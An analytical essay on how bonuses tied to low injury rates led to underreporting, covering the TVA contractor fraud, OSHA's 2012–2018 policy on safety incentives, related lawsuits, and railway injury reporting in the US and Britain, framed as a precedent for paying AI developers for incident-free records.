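The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government corporation, supplied electricity to about 8.7 million people in 2007, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2007). It paid a construction firm more than $2.5 million in bonuses for low injury rates at three nuclear plants from 2004 to 2006, but the reported rates were false. The case is the closest precedent for paying an AI developer for an incident-free record because a public body rewarded a firm, whereas on the Bay Bridge Skyway a contractor rewarded its own workers and supervisors.

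### What TVA paid for

The firm was Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group of Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Its contract took effect in September 2002 and covered maintenance and other work at Browns Ferry in Alabama and at Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee. The firm also worked on the restart of a Browns Ferry reactor that had been idle since 1985. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Construction/Modifications Lessons Learned/Best Practices* (2007) puts the estimated cost of the restart at $1.8 billion over five years, with 12 million hours of construction work.

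*United States v. Cardin* (Alarcón, 2014), the appeal court's opinion in the later criminal case, describes the safety bonus most fully. TVA would pay it if the firm kept the number and rate of injuries at each plant below certain levels. The bonus counted recordable injuries and lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job, both as defined by OSHA. Neither the opinion nor the prosecutors' announcements give the levels or the payment attached to each. The bonus total averages a little over $300,000 per plant per year across the eight plant-years for which a jury later found fraud.

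The missing thresholds matter because they determine how much a single injury cost the firm. If one injury over the limit forfeited a plant's whole payment, the firm could keep about $300,000 by hiding that injury, but would gain nothing by hiding one when the count was far from the limit.

Stone & Webster also earned money for speed. According to Electricity Forum's *TVA to give contractors $42M in bonuses, fees*, TVA agreed to pay the firm $15.5 million in bonuses for the restart, about six times the safety bonuses. The TVA Office of the Inspector General noted that budget and schedule pressures contributed to, or were cited as the cause of, many of the actions it questioned on the project.

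Workers could also win prizes. Auditors found that a contractor had billed TVA $895,000 for safety awards, including a gift certificate for a boat, wide-screen televisions and Wal-Mart gift cards. TVA's managers had already decided not to pay for such awards, but then approved a work order that apparently contradicted that decision. They eventually tried to recover only $255,000. *Shaw Group Unit Fined $6.2 Million for Recordkeeping Improprieties*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, identifies the contractor as Stone & Webster and adds that TVA later discontinued the awards. The Inspector General's summaries list the prizes but not the conditions for winning them. If the prizes depended on injury counts, both workers and their employer stood to lose by recording injuries honestly.

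### How more than 80 injuries disappeared

In March 2003, Stone & Webster hired Walter Cardin as a medical case manager at Browns Ferry. He treated injured workers, documented their injuries and recommended how to classify them under OSHA's rules. The firm later gave him the same duties at Sequoyah and Watts Bar. Prosecutors refer to him as the firm's safety manager.

When injuries threatened the bonuses, Cardin misclassified them in three ways, according to the trade magazine ISHN's article *Contractor falsified safety health records in order to collect bonuses*. He marked some as not recordable, usually by treating them as first aid cases. He marked others as involving no lost time, which left them in the log but took them out of the second count. He attributed others to causes outside work, which kept them out of the log altogether. Prosecutors said the evidence showed that he had "intentionally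 misrepresented or simply lied" about how injuries happened and how serious they were (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee, *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager at TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*, 2013).

The trial evidence covered more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. Workers seldom hide injuries this serious because they need treatment, and these workers did go to the firm's medical staff. The suppression happened afterwards, in the injury log. The person filling in the log doesn't need treatment, and the bonus at stake is the whole firm's. Serious injuries can then be left out along with minor ones, so the ratio between the two may look normal.

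Some workers testified that Cardin's fraud had delayed or denied them proper medical treatment. The prosecutors' announcement does not give the number of these workers. The motive may have been that, under the recording rules, an injury treated only with first aid can often stay off the log. William Killian, the US Attorney, said that workers also became more reluctant to report injuries, that employers failed to fix hazards, and that people kept working with conditions that put them and others at risk. He offered no measurements of these effects, but workers' reluctance to report injuries would have made the log even less accurate.

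### Who noticed, and who could have checked

TVA officials noticed discrepancies in the injury log and contacted OSHA, according to Reliable Plant's *OSHA fines maintenance company at TVA plants $191K*, which reprints the agency's announcement. OSHA found that Stone & Webster had failed to record 84 injuries between 2004 and 2006. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, dates the Watts Bar case to 29 August 2006, which is probably when the inspection began, while ENR puts OSHA's citations in 2007. By September 2006 the government was investigating the firm and Shaw had hired a lawyer for Cardin, so the false figures had gone unchallenged for roughly two and a half years.

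TVA was in the best position to check the injury rate it was paying for, and it could have made access to clinic and payroll records a condition of the bonus. Its independent Inspector General could see all of TVA's records, issue subpoenas and take anonymous tips. The office had also posted investigators and auditors at Browns Ferry during the restart. By August 2007 it had completed 27 audits and inspections of the project. Their main subjects were overheads, working hours, tools, inventory, contract compliance and the bonuses for reaching construction milestones. Routine comparison of injury logs with medical records was not among them, although investigators were by then looking into injury reporting.

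The auditors had a financial reason for choosing these subjects. Their audits had saved or recovered about $18.5 million, mostly from overhead rates and invoices, while an injury log affected TVA's costs mainly through the bonus. The auditors found that contractors had billed for hours when no record showed their workers on site, and they recommended checking time reports against gate records and surveillance. An injury log kept by the contractor needed the same kind of check.

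TVA's own medical service at its nuclear plants was unlikely to provide a check on the injury log. The TVA Office of the Inspector General found in 2007 that the service had no stated objectives, policies or procedures. OSHA could audit the log, but at the rate GAO found for high-hazard worksites, it would have audited a given plant about once every 500 years.

The investigation took six years, largely because fraud takes so much work to prove. Investigators reviewed more than 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. For each injury, they had to establish what had happened, what treatment the worker received and whether the rules required it to be recorded. A criminal conviction also required proof that Cardin intended to deceive. More than 50 witnesses testified for the prosecution at trial. Almost 40 of them were injured employees, and a TVA agent presented evidence about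 almost 40 other injured employees. The civil case against the firm settled much sooner, about two years after the investigation began.

### The settlement and the prosecution

OSHA proposed fines of $191,700, including a $63,000 penalty for wilful violations at each plant. ENR later gave the fine as $153,600. Violation Tracker lists $51,200 for Watts Bar, exactly a third of that, so OSHA probably reduced the penalties at each plant equally. The lower fine comes to about $1,800 for each unrecorded injury, compared with about $30,000 in bonuses.

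Stone & Webster then paid $6.2 million to settle the government's civil claims. Prosecutors date the payment to December 2008, when the firm signed the agreement. World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* puts it in early 2009 because the Justice Department announced the agreement on 22 January 2009.

In the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Federal Jury Convicts Former Shaw Group Safety Manager Of Major Fraud* (2012), prosecutors said that the firm had paid back twice the amount of the improper bonuses, which implies bonuses of $3.1 million. This is consistent with the "over $2.5 million" they gave for the criminal case, and the difference may be because the civil claims also covered 2003.

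The firm also accepted two years of monitoring by the Inspector General, who would make sure it ran a compliance and ethics programme for its TVA work. No TVA contractor had signed such an agreement before. In ENR's *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records*, a spokeswoman said that the firm had cooperated once it realised the records were wrong, that it had admitted no wrongdoing, and that TVA had never claimed it was in default.

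A grand jury indicted Cardin in late 2011 and replaced the charges in July 2012 with eight counts of major fraud, a crime that applies to government contracts worth at least $1 million. Prosecutors described false figures at all three plants in 2004 and 2005 and at two of them in 2006, a total of eight plant-years. A trial jury convicted him in November 2012 on every count, each of which carried up to ten years in prison.

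Judge Curtis Collier sentenced Cardin in April 2013 to 78 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence was at the bottom of the recommended range of 78 to 97 months, which Cardin's false testimony had raised. He had told the jury that he did not deliberately misclassify injuries and did not know the bonuses depended on his classifications. Investigators had found emails he had sent about the link between classifications and bonuses, and more evidence of it in his desk drawers. Collier cited deterrence and retribution as the purposes of the sentence.

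On appeal, Cardin challenged his lawyer's independence, the wording of the indictment, the strength of the evidence and the length of the sentence. He conceded that all or nearly all of the injuries discussed at trial were recordable but maintained he had made honest mistakes. The court rejected all four arguments in August 2014.

### One dishonest manager?

The evidence that Cardin lied is strong, but his dishonesty doesn't show that the contract was harmless. The bonuses went to the firm, and he told the appeal court that he had received no direct financial benefit. He may have lied to please his employer or keep his job, and either motive would have come from the money TVA was offering.

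Cardin said in his defence that he had followed company procedure. He said he was the first of three people to evaluate each injury, along with a doctor and the safety director, Peter Chin, who had final authority and sometimes overruled him. If this is true, others had a chance to correct the classifications. But Cardin had a motive to spread the blame, and the judge found that he had lied about other things.

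The trial was also a poor test of how much Cardin's superiors knew. Shaw had hired Cardin's lawyer, and after dismissing Cardin in February 2009 it agreed to keep paying his legal costs unless it decided that his interests conflicted with its own. Prosecutors asked the court to examine the arrangement. The trial judge found a serious potential for conflict, because the lawyer might be unable to help Cardin if he wanted to blame Shaw, but Cardin chose to keep the lawyer. He later complained that the jury had heard little about the firm's systemic problems. Alarcón answered that Cardin had presented the company-procedure defence in his own testimony.

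Cardin was responsible for classifying injuries at all three plants, so the false figures could have come from one dishonest manager rather than a company policy. Better evidence of a policy would come from the firm's other sites, where someone else classified the injuries and no customer paid for a low injury rate.

It is therefore unclear whether anyone told Cardin to falsify the log, but the contract gave his employer a financial reason to undercount injuries. TVA paid Stone & Webster according to a number that the firm's own employee produced, and the firm could overrule or dismiss him. In a bad year, a case manager who recorded injuries accurately would have cost the firm several hundred thousand dollars at a single plant.

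### What the firm risked in 2004

In 2004, nobody at Stone & Webster could have known that the firm would pay $6.2 million, but we can still work out how likely detection had to be to make hiding the injuries unprofitable. As with the injured worker, hiding pays when the expected penalty, q × S, is smaller than the bonus, B, which was $2.5 million here.

| Penalty if caught | Size | Detection rate needed to outweigh the bonus |
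|---|---|---|
| OSHA's proposed fines | $191,700 | Impossible |
| The civil settlement | $6.2 million | 40% |
| Loss of the contract (assumed profit) | $50 million | 5% |

OSHA's proposed fines would have equaled less than 8% of the bonuses, even if detection had been certain. The chance of an OSHA audit at any of the three plants over three years was about 1.7%. If audits had been the only way to get caught, the expected penalty would have been about $110,000, including the settlement as well as the fines. The real chance of detection was higher because TVA was also looking at the log. But even if being caught meant repaying two and a half times the bonus, a firm could still expect to come out ahead if it thought it had a better than 60% chance of escaping notice.

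The last row assumes a 5% profit on a contract worth $1 billion. ISHN describes the contract as worth more than that over ten years, while ENR gives $10 billion. Even a small risk of losing a contract this large could have outweighed the bonus. But the threat was weak in 2004. TVA had never debarred a contractor (barred it from further work) and did not set up a process for doing so until 2010, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General (2013). TVA let the first firm it debarred, a supplier of storage casks for nuclear fuel, return after sixty days.

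## How the US workplace safety regulator responded

OSHA grew stricter about prizes for low injury rates between 2012 and 2016, and in 2018 it mostly allowed them again. Employers have long been forbidden to punish workers for reporting injuries, but OSHA has changed its position on whether canceling a prize after an injury punishes the person who reported it.

### Why OSHA needs honest logs

Most US employers with more than ten workers must keep an injury log, write a report on each case and post a yearly summary at the workplace. According to OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016), it uses these records to find the workplaces where people are most at risk, follow trends in hazards and judge whether its own enforcement works.

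OSHA uses injury rates to help choose which sites to inspect, so an employer who leaves injuries out of the log also lowers the chance of an inspection. In effect, OSHA itself gives employers a small reward for a clean record. It can hardly avoid this if it wants to send inspectors to the most dangerous sites, so it needs workers to feel free to report injuries.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep accurate records. Section 11(c) also forbids them to discriminate "in any manner" against a worker who exercises a right under the Act, and OSHA counts reporting an injury as such a right. Firing someone for reporting an injury is plainly illegal, but it is less clear whether an employer may cancel a prize raffle because someone reported one.

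### The 2012 memo

In *Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices*, Richard Fairfax (2012), a deputy assistant secretary at OSHA, told the agency's regional offices that cancelling a prize, like disciplining a worker, could be illegal. He listed four practices that can discourage injury reports. Three were forms of discipline: punishing everyone who gets hurt regardless of fault, punishing people for reporting late when they had not realised they were injured, and using safety rules, especially vague ones such as "work carefully", as a pretext for punishing workers who report injuries. The fourth was offering a prize or bonus that a worker or their whole team loses when somebody reports an injury.

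Fairfax took his test from *Burlington Northern v. White*, a 2006 Supreme Court case about employment discrimination. One important factor was whether the prize was big enough that losing it "might have dissuaded reasonable workers from" reporting. This is close to asking whether B exceeds v + qS for a typical worker.

He also pointed out a second violation. If a prize is large enough to stop workers from reporting injuries, the employer's log will omit injuries that the law requires it to include. He thought this more likely when a report would lose the whole crew the prize, and he warned that the risk of illegal retaliation may grow when managers' bonuses depend on low injury rates. For employers who still wanted to offer rewards, he suggested T-shirts for safety committee members, modest rewards for good suggestions, or a party once the whole company had finished its safety training.

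Unions liked the memo. Peg Seminario of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, told colleagues it should help them in complaints to OSHA and in direct dealings with employers, according to EHS Today's *Your Incentive Program Might Be Illegal!* Employers objected. In November 2012 Jordan Barab, another deputy assistant secretary, said OSHA had asked employers for studies or statistics showing that rate-based programmes improve safety, but none had supplied any, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. The lack of a response is weak evidence that the programmes don't work, because GAO could find only six acceptable studies of any kind of incentive scheme.

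The memo was weak in practice because OSHA can act under section 11(c) only if the worker files a complaint within 30 days of the retaliation. Many workers don't know this, and those who are afraid to report an injury to their foreman are unlikely to file a complaint with the government.

### The 2016 rule

OSHA next proposed, in November 2013, that employers submit their injury records electronically so that it could post each workplace's figures online. Participants at a public meeting two months later warned that this would give employers a new reason to discourage reports. Some employers' groups objected that OSHA would use the records to shame companies in front of customers and job applicants, even though companies must log injuries whether or not anyone was at fault.

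Both groups expected a published injury count to affect a company's business. OSHA went ahead with publication but added protections for people who report. The final rule of May 2016 forbids employers to fire or otherwise discriminate against a worker for reporting a work-related injury or illness (29 CFR 1904.35(b)(1)(iv)). Employers already had this duty, but OSHA could now issue a citation (a formal notice of violation, usually with a fine) without waiting for a complaint, and had six months to do it.

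The clause does not mention prizes, but OSHA discussed them in the preamble, the explanation an agency publishes with a rule. OSHA wrote that an employer breaks the rule by denying a worker a benefit, such as a bonus, because the worker reported an injury. Employers could still reward people for following safety rules or pointing out hazards.

In the preamble, OSHA had better evidence that discipline deters reporting than that prizes do. At workplaces OSHA had surveyed that had policies of punishing workers who report injuries, about half the workers said the policy deterred reporting. OSHA gave no comparable figure for prizes. It relied on GAO's reports, examples from unions and doctors, and the Bay Bridge Skyway, where it said the state auditor had found that the incentive programme probably caused significant underreporting. That claim goes further than the workers' own accounts, since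 far more of them mentioned fear of retaliation than the incentives.

Some commenters asked OSHA to exempt outcome bonuses paid to workers who keep their blood lead levels low. OSHA replied only that it did not intend to ban every incentive programme. A laboratory measures the lead, so workers can't lower the result by staying silent. These bonuses therefore avoid most of the trouble with rewarding a low injury count, although a worker could still skip the test.

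In October 2016 Dorothy Dougherty (2016), in *Interpretation of 1904.35(b)(1)(i) and (iv)*, set out what OSHA would have to prove:

- The worker reported a work-related injury or illness.
- The employer took an adverse action, meaning one that would deter a reasonable worker from reporting.
- The employer did so because of the report, and not for a legitimate business reason.

Withholding a substantial prize simply because somebody reported an injury, without looking at how it happened, would probably meet this test.

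Three weeks later Thomas Galassi (2016), in *Interim Enforcement Procedures for New Recordkeeping Requirements Under 29 CFR 1904.35*, told inspectors how to apply the clause. The normal fine would be $5,345, rising to as much as $12,471 if an area director thought it necessary for deterrence. A citation also had to require a remedy for the worker and a change to the policy behind the retaliation, and in the model settlement the employer agreed to change its incentive programme. OSHA had suggested in the preamble that an employer who denied a group its bonus could pay it retroactively to everyone, which for a large crew could easily cost more than the fine.

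Galassi's procedures had a serious gap, because inspectors could cite an employer under the clause only if they could identify a worker who had suffered for reporting an injury or trying to. If a prize kept every injured worker quiet, the employer never withheld it, and there was no adverse action to cite. The clause was therefore easiest to enforce where someone had come forward despite the prize. OSHA could still cite the employer for an incomplete log, but it would first have to discover the missing injuries.

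### The challenge in court

In July 2016, before OSHA had enforced the clause, several trade associations, an insurer and three of its customers sued in federal court in Texas. They asked the court to block the clause and related provisions nationwide, insofar as they restricted routine drug tests after accidents and prizes tied to injury records. They argued that such programmes prevent injuries and that more people would be hurt without them.

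The trade associations' evidence consisted mostly of beliefs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas examined it in some detail in *TEXO ABC/AGC Inc et al v. Perez et al* (2016). TEXO, a Texas construction association, had surveyed its members. Of those who replied, 81% had incentive programmes tied to fewer injuries, and 89% believed that their incentive and drug-testing programmes helped to reduce injuries. In a national builders' association's survey, 37% of respondents had such incentives. Neither association told the court how many members had answered.

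The insurer, Great American, had compared injuries at its customers' companies before and after they adopted its model incentive scheme. But the companies had improved training, supervision and accident investigation at the same time, and the court found that the insurer's witness gave no factual basis for crediting the incentives rather than the other changes. One customer, Atlantic Precast Concrete, already had an incentive scheme and post-accident drug tests in an earlier safety programme that it called much less effective, so the newer programme's better results did not come simply from offering a prize.

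The government's lawyers answered that a fall in reported injuries could mean less reporting. Judge Sam Lindsay refused the injunction on 28 November 2016, three days before enforcement began. He found the employers' fears speculative and noted that none of the employers had explained why they couldn't adapt their programmes to the rule. He also read the rule as not banning injury-based prizes outright, so each scheme would need its own assessment. The ruling did not decide whether the employers would eventually win.

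In February 2017, after President Trump took office, the AFL-CIO and the United Steelworkers asked to defend the clause themselves in case the new administration wouldn't, according to Law360's *TEXO ABC/AGC Inc et al v. Perez et al*. The docket service PacerMonitor lists the case as terminated that June.

A second suit, filed in Oklahoma in January 2017 by the National Association of Home Builders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others, lasted much longer. The court paused it while OSHA reconsidered the rule. In January 2019 OSHA cut back the electronic reporting requirements but kept the ban on retaliation, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, and the employers then narrowed their complaint to that ban. The home builders argued that the ban conflicted with the procedures Congress set in the 1970 Act, according to the roofing contractors' association NRCA. In March 2024 the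 judge dismissed the case without prejudice, leaving the plaintiffs free to sue again, and in May he entered judgment for the government (Law360's *National Turkey Federation*). Neither suit seems to have produced a ruling on whether a lost prize can count as retaliation.

### The 2018 memo

By then, OSHA had changed its interpretation of the rule without amending it. On 11 October 2018, Kim Stille (2018) told regional offices in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* that the clause does not prohibit incentive programmes. Rewards for reporting hazards or near misses are always allowed. Rate-based programmes are also allowed unless employers run them in a way that discourages reporting. An employer may withhold a prize because of a reported injury if it has taken "adequate precautions" to ensure that workers feel free to report.

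Stille warned that a statement encouraging reports and promising no retaliation may not be adequate by itself, particularly when a worker stands to lose a substantial reward. She then gave three examples of measures that would probably offset the deterrent effect of a prize:

- a scheme that rewards workers for identifying unsafe conditions;
- training for all employees on their reporting rights and responsibilities and on the employer's policy against retaliation;
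- a way of accurately evaluating how willing employees are to report injuries and illnesses.

She did not say whether an employer needs all of them or only one.

None of these measures reduces the prize that an injured worker gives up by reporting. Paying for hazard reports can raise v slightly if the worker can also claim the reward for pointing out what caused the injury. Training may reduce the fear of being fired, but not the fear of depriving nineteen colleagues of a prize. Evaluating willingness to report is the most useful measure because it could reveal a low p. But Stille did not explain how accurate the evaluation has to be, or what an employer should do if it finds that a third of the crew would hide a sprain.

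Stille's memo also changed the test for motive. Under Dougherty's reading, a report alone was not a legitimate business reason to cancel a prize. Stille's memo says an employer violates the clause only if it acts to penalise the worker for reporting "rather than for the legitimate purpose of promoting workplace safety and health". Nearly every employer with a safety prize can claim that purpose, many of them truthfully.

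### A cancelled raffle under both readings

Dougherty gave the example of an employer who raffles off a $500 gift card at the end of each month in which nobody has an injury that keeps them off work. Suppose that on the 28th, one worker in a crew of twenty strains her back, reports it and misses two days, and the employer cancels the raffle.

| What the employer did | October 2016 reading | October 2018 reading |
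|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the raffle because of the injury; only precaution is a poster promising no retaliation | Probably a violation | Possibly a violation |
| Cancelled the raffle because of the injury; also rewards hazard reports, trains everyone and surveys willingness to report | Probably a violation | No citation |
| Cancelled the raffle because some of the crew had not worn hard hats, whether or not anyone was hurt | No violation | No violation |

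The two readings differ most in the middle row. The crew loses the same gift card under both, but in 2016 the employer's other good practices would not have excused the cancellation.

In the earlier model, this raffle would not lead anyone to hide an injury. Each worker has a one-in-twenty chance of winning, worth $25. If the injured worker gives her colleagues' combined loss of $475 a tenth of the weight of her own, as in the crew bonus example, her effective B is $72.50. That is less than the $200 that even the worker with the cut hand gained by reporting. The 2016 reading arguably covered a scheme that does little harm, unless the crew would be much angrier about losing the raffle than the money suggests.

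If the prize is a $40,000 pickup truck, B becomes $5,800 ($2,000 + $3,800). The worker then hides the strained back as well as the cut hand and reports only the broken wrist. Stille expected more of employers who offer substantial rewards, but neither she nor Dougherty set a dollar limit. An inspector could check a cap on the prize's value more easily than a safety culture, and a cap would reduce B directly.

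### What each side says

The Incentive Federation, a trade body, welcomed the 2018 memo. Brian Galonek, a board member who runs All Star Incentive Marketing, blamed OSHA's earlier position on badly designed programmes that raffled off pickup trucks and trips to Hawaii to a single winner, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification*. He wrote that it was "no wonder" people hid injuries under such a design, though he thought the employers had meant well and that properly built schemes work. Because Galonek sells incentive schemes, his admission that some led people to hide injuries is more credible than his claim that good ones work, for which he offered no figures.

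Stille also wrote that many employers adopt these programmes to promote safety, which is probably true. Fairfax had acknowledged in 2012 that the programmes might be well-intentioned. But whatever the employer intended, a worker who wants the prize has a reason to hide a cut hand.

Former officials criticized the memo from the opposite side. David Michaels, who had run OSHA when it wrote the 2016 rule, argued that "no one avoids getting hurt simply to get a prize". That goes too far, since most of the health practitioners in GAO's survey disagreed. Barab, who had also left office, made a better argument. He said most injuries come from hazards the employer is responsible for fixing, such as unguarded machines, slippery floors and missing fall protection, and a prize for the crew gives the employer no reason to fix them.

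Barab mainly objected that inspectors could not apply the 2018 interpretation in practice. He imagined a worker who cuts his hand on an unguarded machine the day before a prize draw for a riding mower. The worker puts his bloody hand in his pocket, drives to a clinic and says he hurt it working on his car. According to Barab, the employer would now be "home free" even if OSHA found out, as long as the company had also rewarded workers for attending safety meetings or trained them to report injuries.

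The memo is somewhat stricter than that. Stille wrote that such measures would *likely* offset the deterrent, and a worker who hid an injury because of the prize is good evidence that they hadn't. Barab is right, though, that she gave inspectors no method for weighing the evidence. His example also shows the weakness of the stricter approach. The worker who wanted the mower never reported his cut and so lost nothing, which means that under Galassi's procedures inspectors would have had no retaliation to cite in 2016 either. They could have cited the employer only for an incomplete log, and perhaps not even for that, since the employer may not have known about the cut.

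### Enforcement and present status

OSHA could enforce the stricter reading from 1 December 2016 until the memo of October 2018, a little over 22 months. It is unclear whether it ever fined anyone under the clause for a cancelled prize. The cases that reached the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals, include two against the US Postal Service. In one, OSHA proposed a penalty of $5,432 in November 2017. In the other, from February 2018, OSHA alleged that a letter carrier in Pittsburgh received a seven-day working suspension because he had reported an injury (Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Order Granting Secretary's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment on Affirmative Defenses*). A disciplinary case like this, with one named victim and a dated punishment, is easier to bring to court than a case about a raffle cancelled for everyone.

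OSHA didn't set up a good way to count complaints about prizes, though such a count would be useful. Galassi asked area offices to track complaints under the rule by typing its number into a free-text description field. Since 2018, regional offices have also had to consult the national enforcement office before issuing any citation over an incentive scheme, which can only make such citations rarer.

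The 2018 reading still appears to be OSHA's position in 2026. The agency's copy of the 2012 memo on its whistleblower site carries a notice that it may no longer represent policy, and Galassi's procedures now open with a note that the 2018 memo prevails wherever the two conflict. A compliance publisher's page dated May 2026 still reproduces Stille's memo in full. The 2018 reading has outlasted two changes of administration, but it rests only on a memo. The employers' law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* that OSHA changed neither the regulation nor the preamble, and that parties can still cite the preamble in contested cases. A future head of OSHA could presumably restore the 2016 reading with another memo.

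No study seems to have measured whether workers reported more injuries after 2016 or fewer after 2018. OSHA wrote in 2016 that it expected enforcement to improve reporting, but it promised to use three years of data to review electronic submission, not prizes. Comparing national injury rates before and after would prove little, because few employers have faced a citation and OSHA started collecting and publishing the electronically submitted data at about the same time. The standard injury forms also don't record whether a workplace offers a prize.

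A researcher would therefore have to identify workplaces that had rate-based programmes in 2016 and 2018 and compare them with similar workplaces that had none. A 2014 rule requires employers to notify OSHA directly of every work-related hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye, and these injuries are hard to hide. If the 2018 memo encouraged suppression, reported minor injuries should have fallen relative to these severe ones at the workplaces with rate-based programmes but not at the others.

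## Railways that tried both prizes and confidential reporting

For almost a century, American railroads competed for a medal that went to the company with the lowest injury rate. Since 2007, some have also promised not to punish workers who report their own mistakes.

### The Harriman medal

Mary Harriman founded the E. H. Harriman award in 1913 in memory of her husband, a railroad pioneer. According to the trade magazine Progressive Railroading, the award went to the railroads with the lowest casualty rates per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Railroads competed in separate groups for gold, silver and bronze awards.

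The award relied on figures from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway safety regulator, but the competing railroads supplied those figures themselves. Each had to send the FRA a monthly list of its accidents and injuries.

In May 2009 the freight railroad Norfolk Southern won the gold medal among the biggest railroads for the twentieth year in a row, as McCabe (2009) reported in *The Virginian-Pilot*. For 2007, its casualty rate was 1.17 and that of its eastern rival CSX was 1.21, according to Richards in the same newspaper. A railroad with 30,000 full-time workers would have recorded 351 casualties at the first rate and 363 at the second, so a difference of about a dozen casualties in a year could decide the medal.

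Stone & Webster could earn TVA's bonus by keeping its injury rate below a fixed level, but a railroad could win the medal only by recording a lower rate than the others. If one railroad hid injuries, its honest rivals could win only by becoming even safer or hiding injuries too. But prestige is harder to value than a $2.5 million bonus, so it is unclear how far a railroad would have gone to win.

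Unions argued that the pressure reached ordinary crews, and some picketed the award ceremonies. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, told Congress that railroads seeking Harriman awards rewarded groups of workers for filing no injury reports over a given period. It said a worker who severed a finger might forgo treatment or face pressure from the team. This is plausible, but a strained back would have been a better example because a severed finger is hard to hide.

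### What Congress heard in 2007

In October 2007 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held a hearing on whether railroads discouraged injury reports. Its chairman, James Oberstar, said the committee had received 200 documented cases of alleged intimidation after an injury report, according to the transcript, *The Impact of Railroad Injury, Accident, and Discipline Policies* (2007). The FRA's latest audits of major railroads had found 352 violations for failing to report employee injuries. An FRA official considered pressure from supervisors a significant issue but said the agency lacked the staff to investigate its extent.

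Workers from Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern testified that supervisors had discouraged them from reporting serious accidents or had delayed their treatment, according to the locomotive engineers' union BLET. Oberstar also criticised the points systems that some railroads used to rank employees by risk. Workers collected points for each accident they reported, whatever else had contributed to it, and those with enough points were classed as problem employees. Joseph Boardman, the head of the FRA, said railroads would freely admit that some of their incentive systems had unintended consequences, including peer pressure.

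Railroads also had a legal reason to dislike injury reports. Under the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, compensation for an injured railway worker depends on fault, and disputes often end in court. An injury report can therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against the railroad. This would have given managers a motive to discourage reports even without safety medals.

Bill Shuster, a Republican member of the committee from Pennsylvania, doubted that intimidation was widespread. He noted that since 1997 FRA rules had required each railroad to adopt a plan banning harassment, and said he understood that railroads had disciplined or fired managers for breaking it. He also objected that two of the witnesses were suing railroads and a third was a lawyer in such cases. His best evidence was that employee deaths had fallen from 33 in 1996 to 16 in 2006. Deaths are hard to hide, so at least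 part of the improvement was probably real, although he ended his comparison in a year with a record low.

Other figures are less reassuring. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, reported that employee casualty rates fell by 78% from 1990 to 2012 and by 51% from 2000 to 2012. Train accident rates fell by 51% and 44% over the same periods. These figures imply that in the 1990s the casualty rate fell by about 55% and the train accident rate by about 13%. A derailment is much harder to hide than a sore back, so this is the pattern that suppression would produce. But workers also get hurt in ways unrelated to train accidents, such as slipping off a ladder, and railroads may have made that work safer.

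### The orders against Norfolk Southern

Congress had recently strengthened the Federal Railroad Safety Act when the committee met. The amended law prohibits railroads from discriminating against workers for reporting injuries and allows punitive damages of up to $250,000. OSHA investigates complaints under the law.

OSHA issued four orders against Norfolk Southern between June 2012 and February 2013:

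- In June 2012 OSHA ordered the company to pay $802,169 to three whistleblowers after it had dismissed injured workers.
- In August, OSHA (2012) ordered it to pay more than $932,000 over the dismissal of two more.
- In November, it owed more than $288,000 to a worker in Savannah, according to OSHA's *Norfolk Southern Railway Co. ordered by US Labor Department to pay*.
- The February 2013 order awarded $1,121,099 to three former workers, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

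These sums total more than $3.1 million for nine workers, including back pay and legal costs in some cases. The average of about $350,000 per worker is roughly 65 times the normal fine of $5,345 under OSHA's general rule against retaliation. OSHA said the company's conduct had created a "chilling effect" across the railroad industry.

Norfolk Southern planned to appeal the Savannah order. A spokesman called the investigation flawed and one-sided because the company could not question the worker under oath or cross-examine his witnesses (Claims Journal, 2012). The orders were an agency's findings, not court verdicts. They also concern people who did report their injuries, so they don't show how many others stayed silent or whether the company deserved its medals. But seeing one colleague dismissed is enough to teach a crew that they might lose their jobs for reporting an injury.

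In January 2012, before any of these four orders, the industry's association announced that it would retire the Harriman award after that May's ceremony. A spokeswoman said a programme for sharing best practice would replace it (Progressive Railroading, *Harriman and Hammond awards to be 'retired'*, 2012). Retaliation continued after the award ended. In June 2020 OSHA ordered Norfolk Southern to reinstate an Atlanta worker it had dismissed after they reported an injury, and to pay more than $150,000 in back wages and $75,000 in punitive damages. The medal may have added to the pressure, but it cannot have been the only cause.

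### Britain's missing injuries

In Britain, by contrast, investigators estimated how many railway injuries went unreported. Network Rail owns and maintains the country's main rail network. British rules required it to report major injuries, such as most fractures, and injuries that left someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days. In April 2010 the industry's regulator, the Office of Rail Regulation, questioned why Network Rail was reporting only about one over-three-day injury for each major one. The company's chairman later agreed to an independent review by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry safety body.

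The reviewers used the ratio of minor to severe injuries as a test of suppression. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) gives the number of over-three-day injuries recorded for each major injury:

| Year | Maintenance (mostly own staff) | Infrastructure projects (mostly contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
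| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Six four-week periods after new guidance, 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

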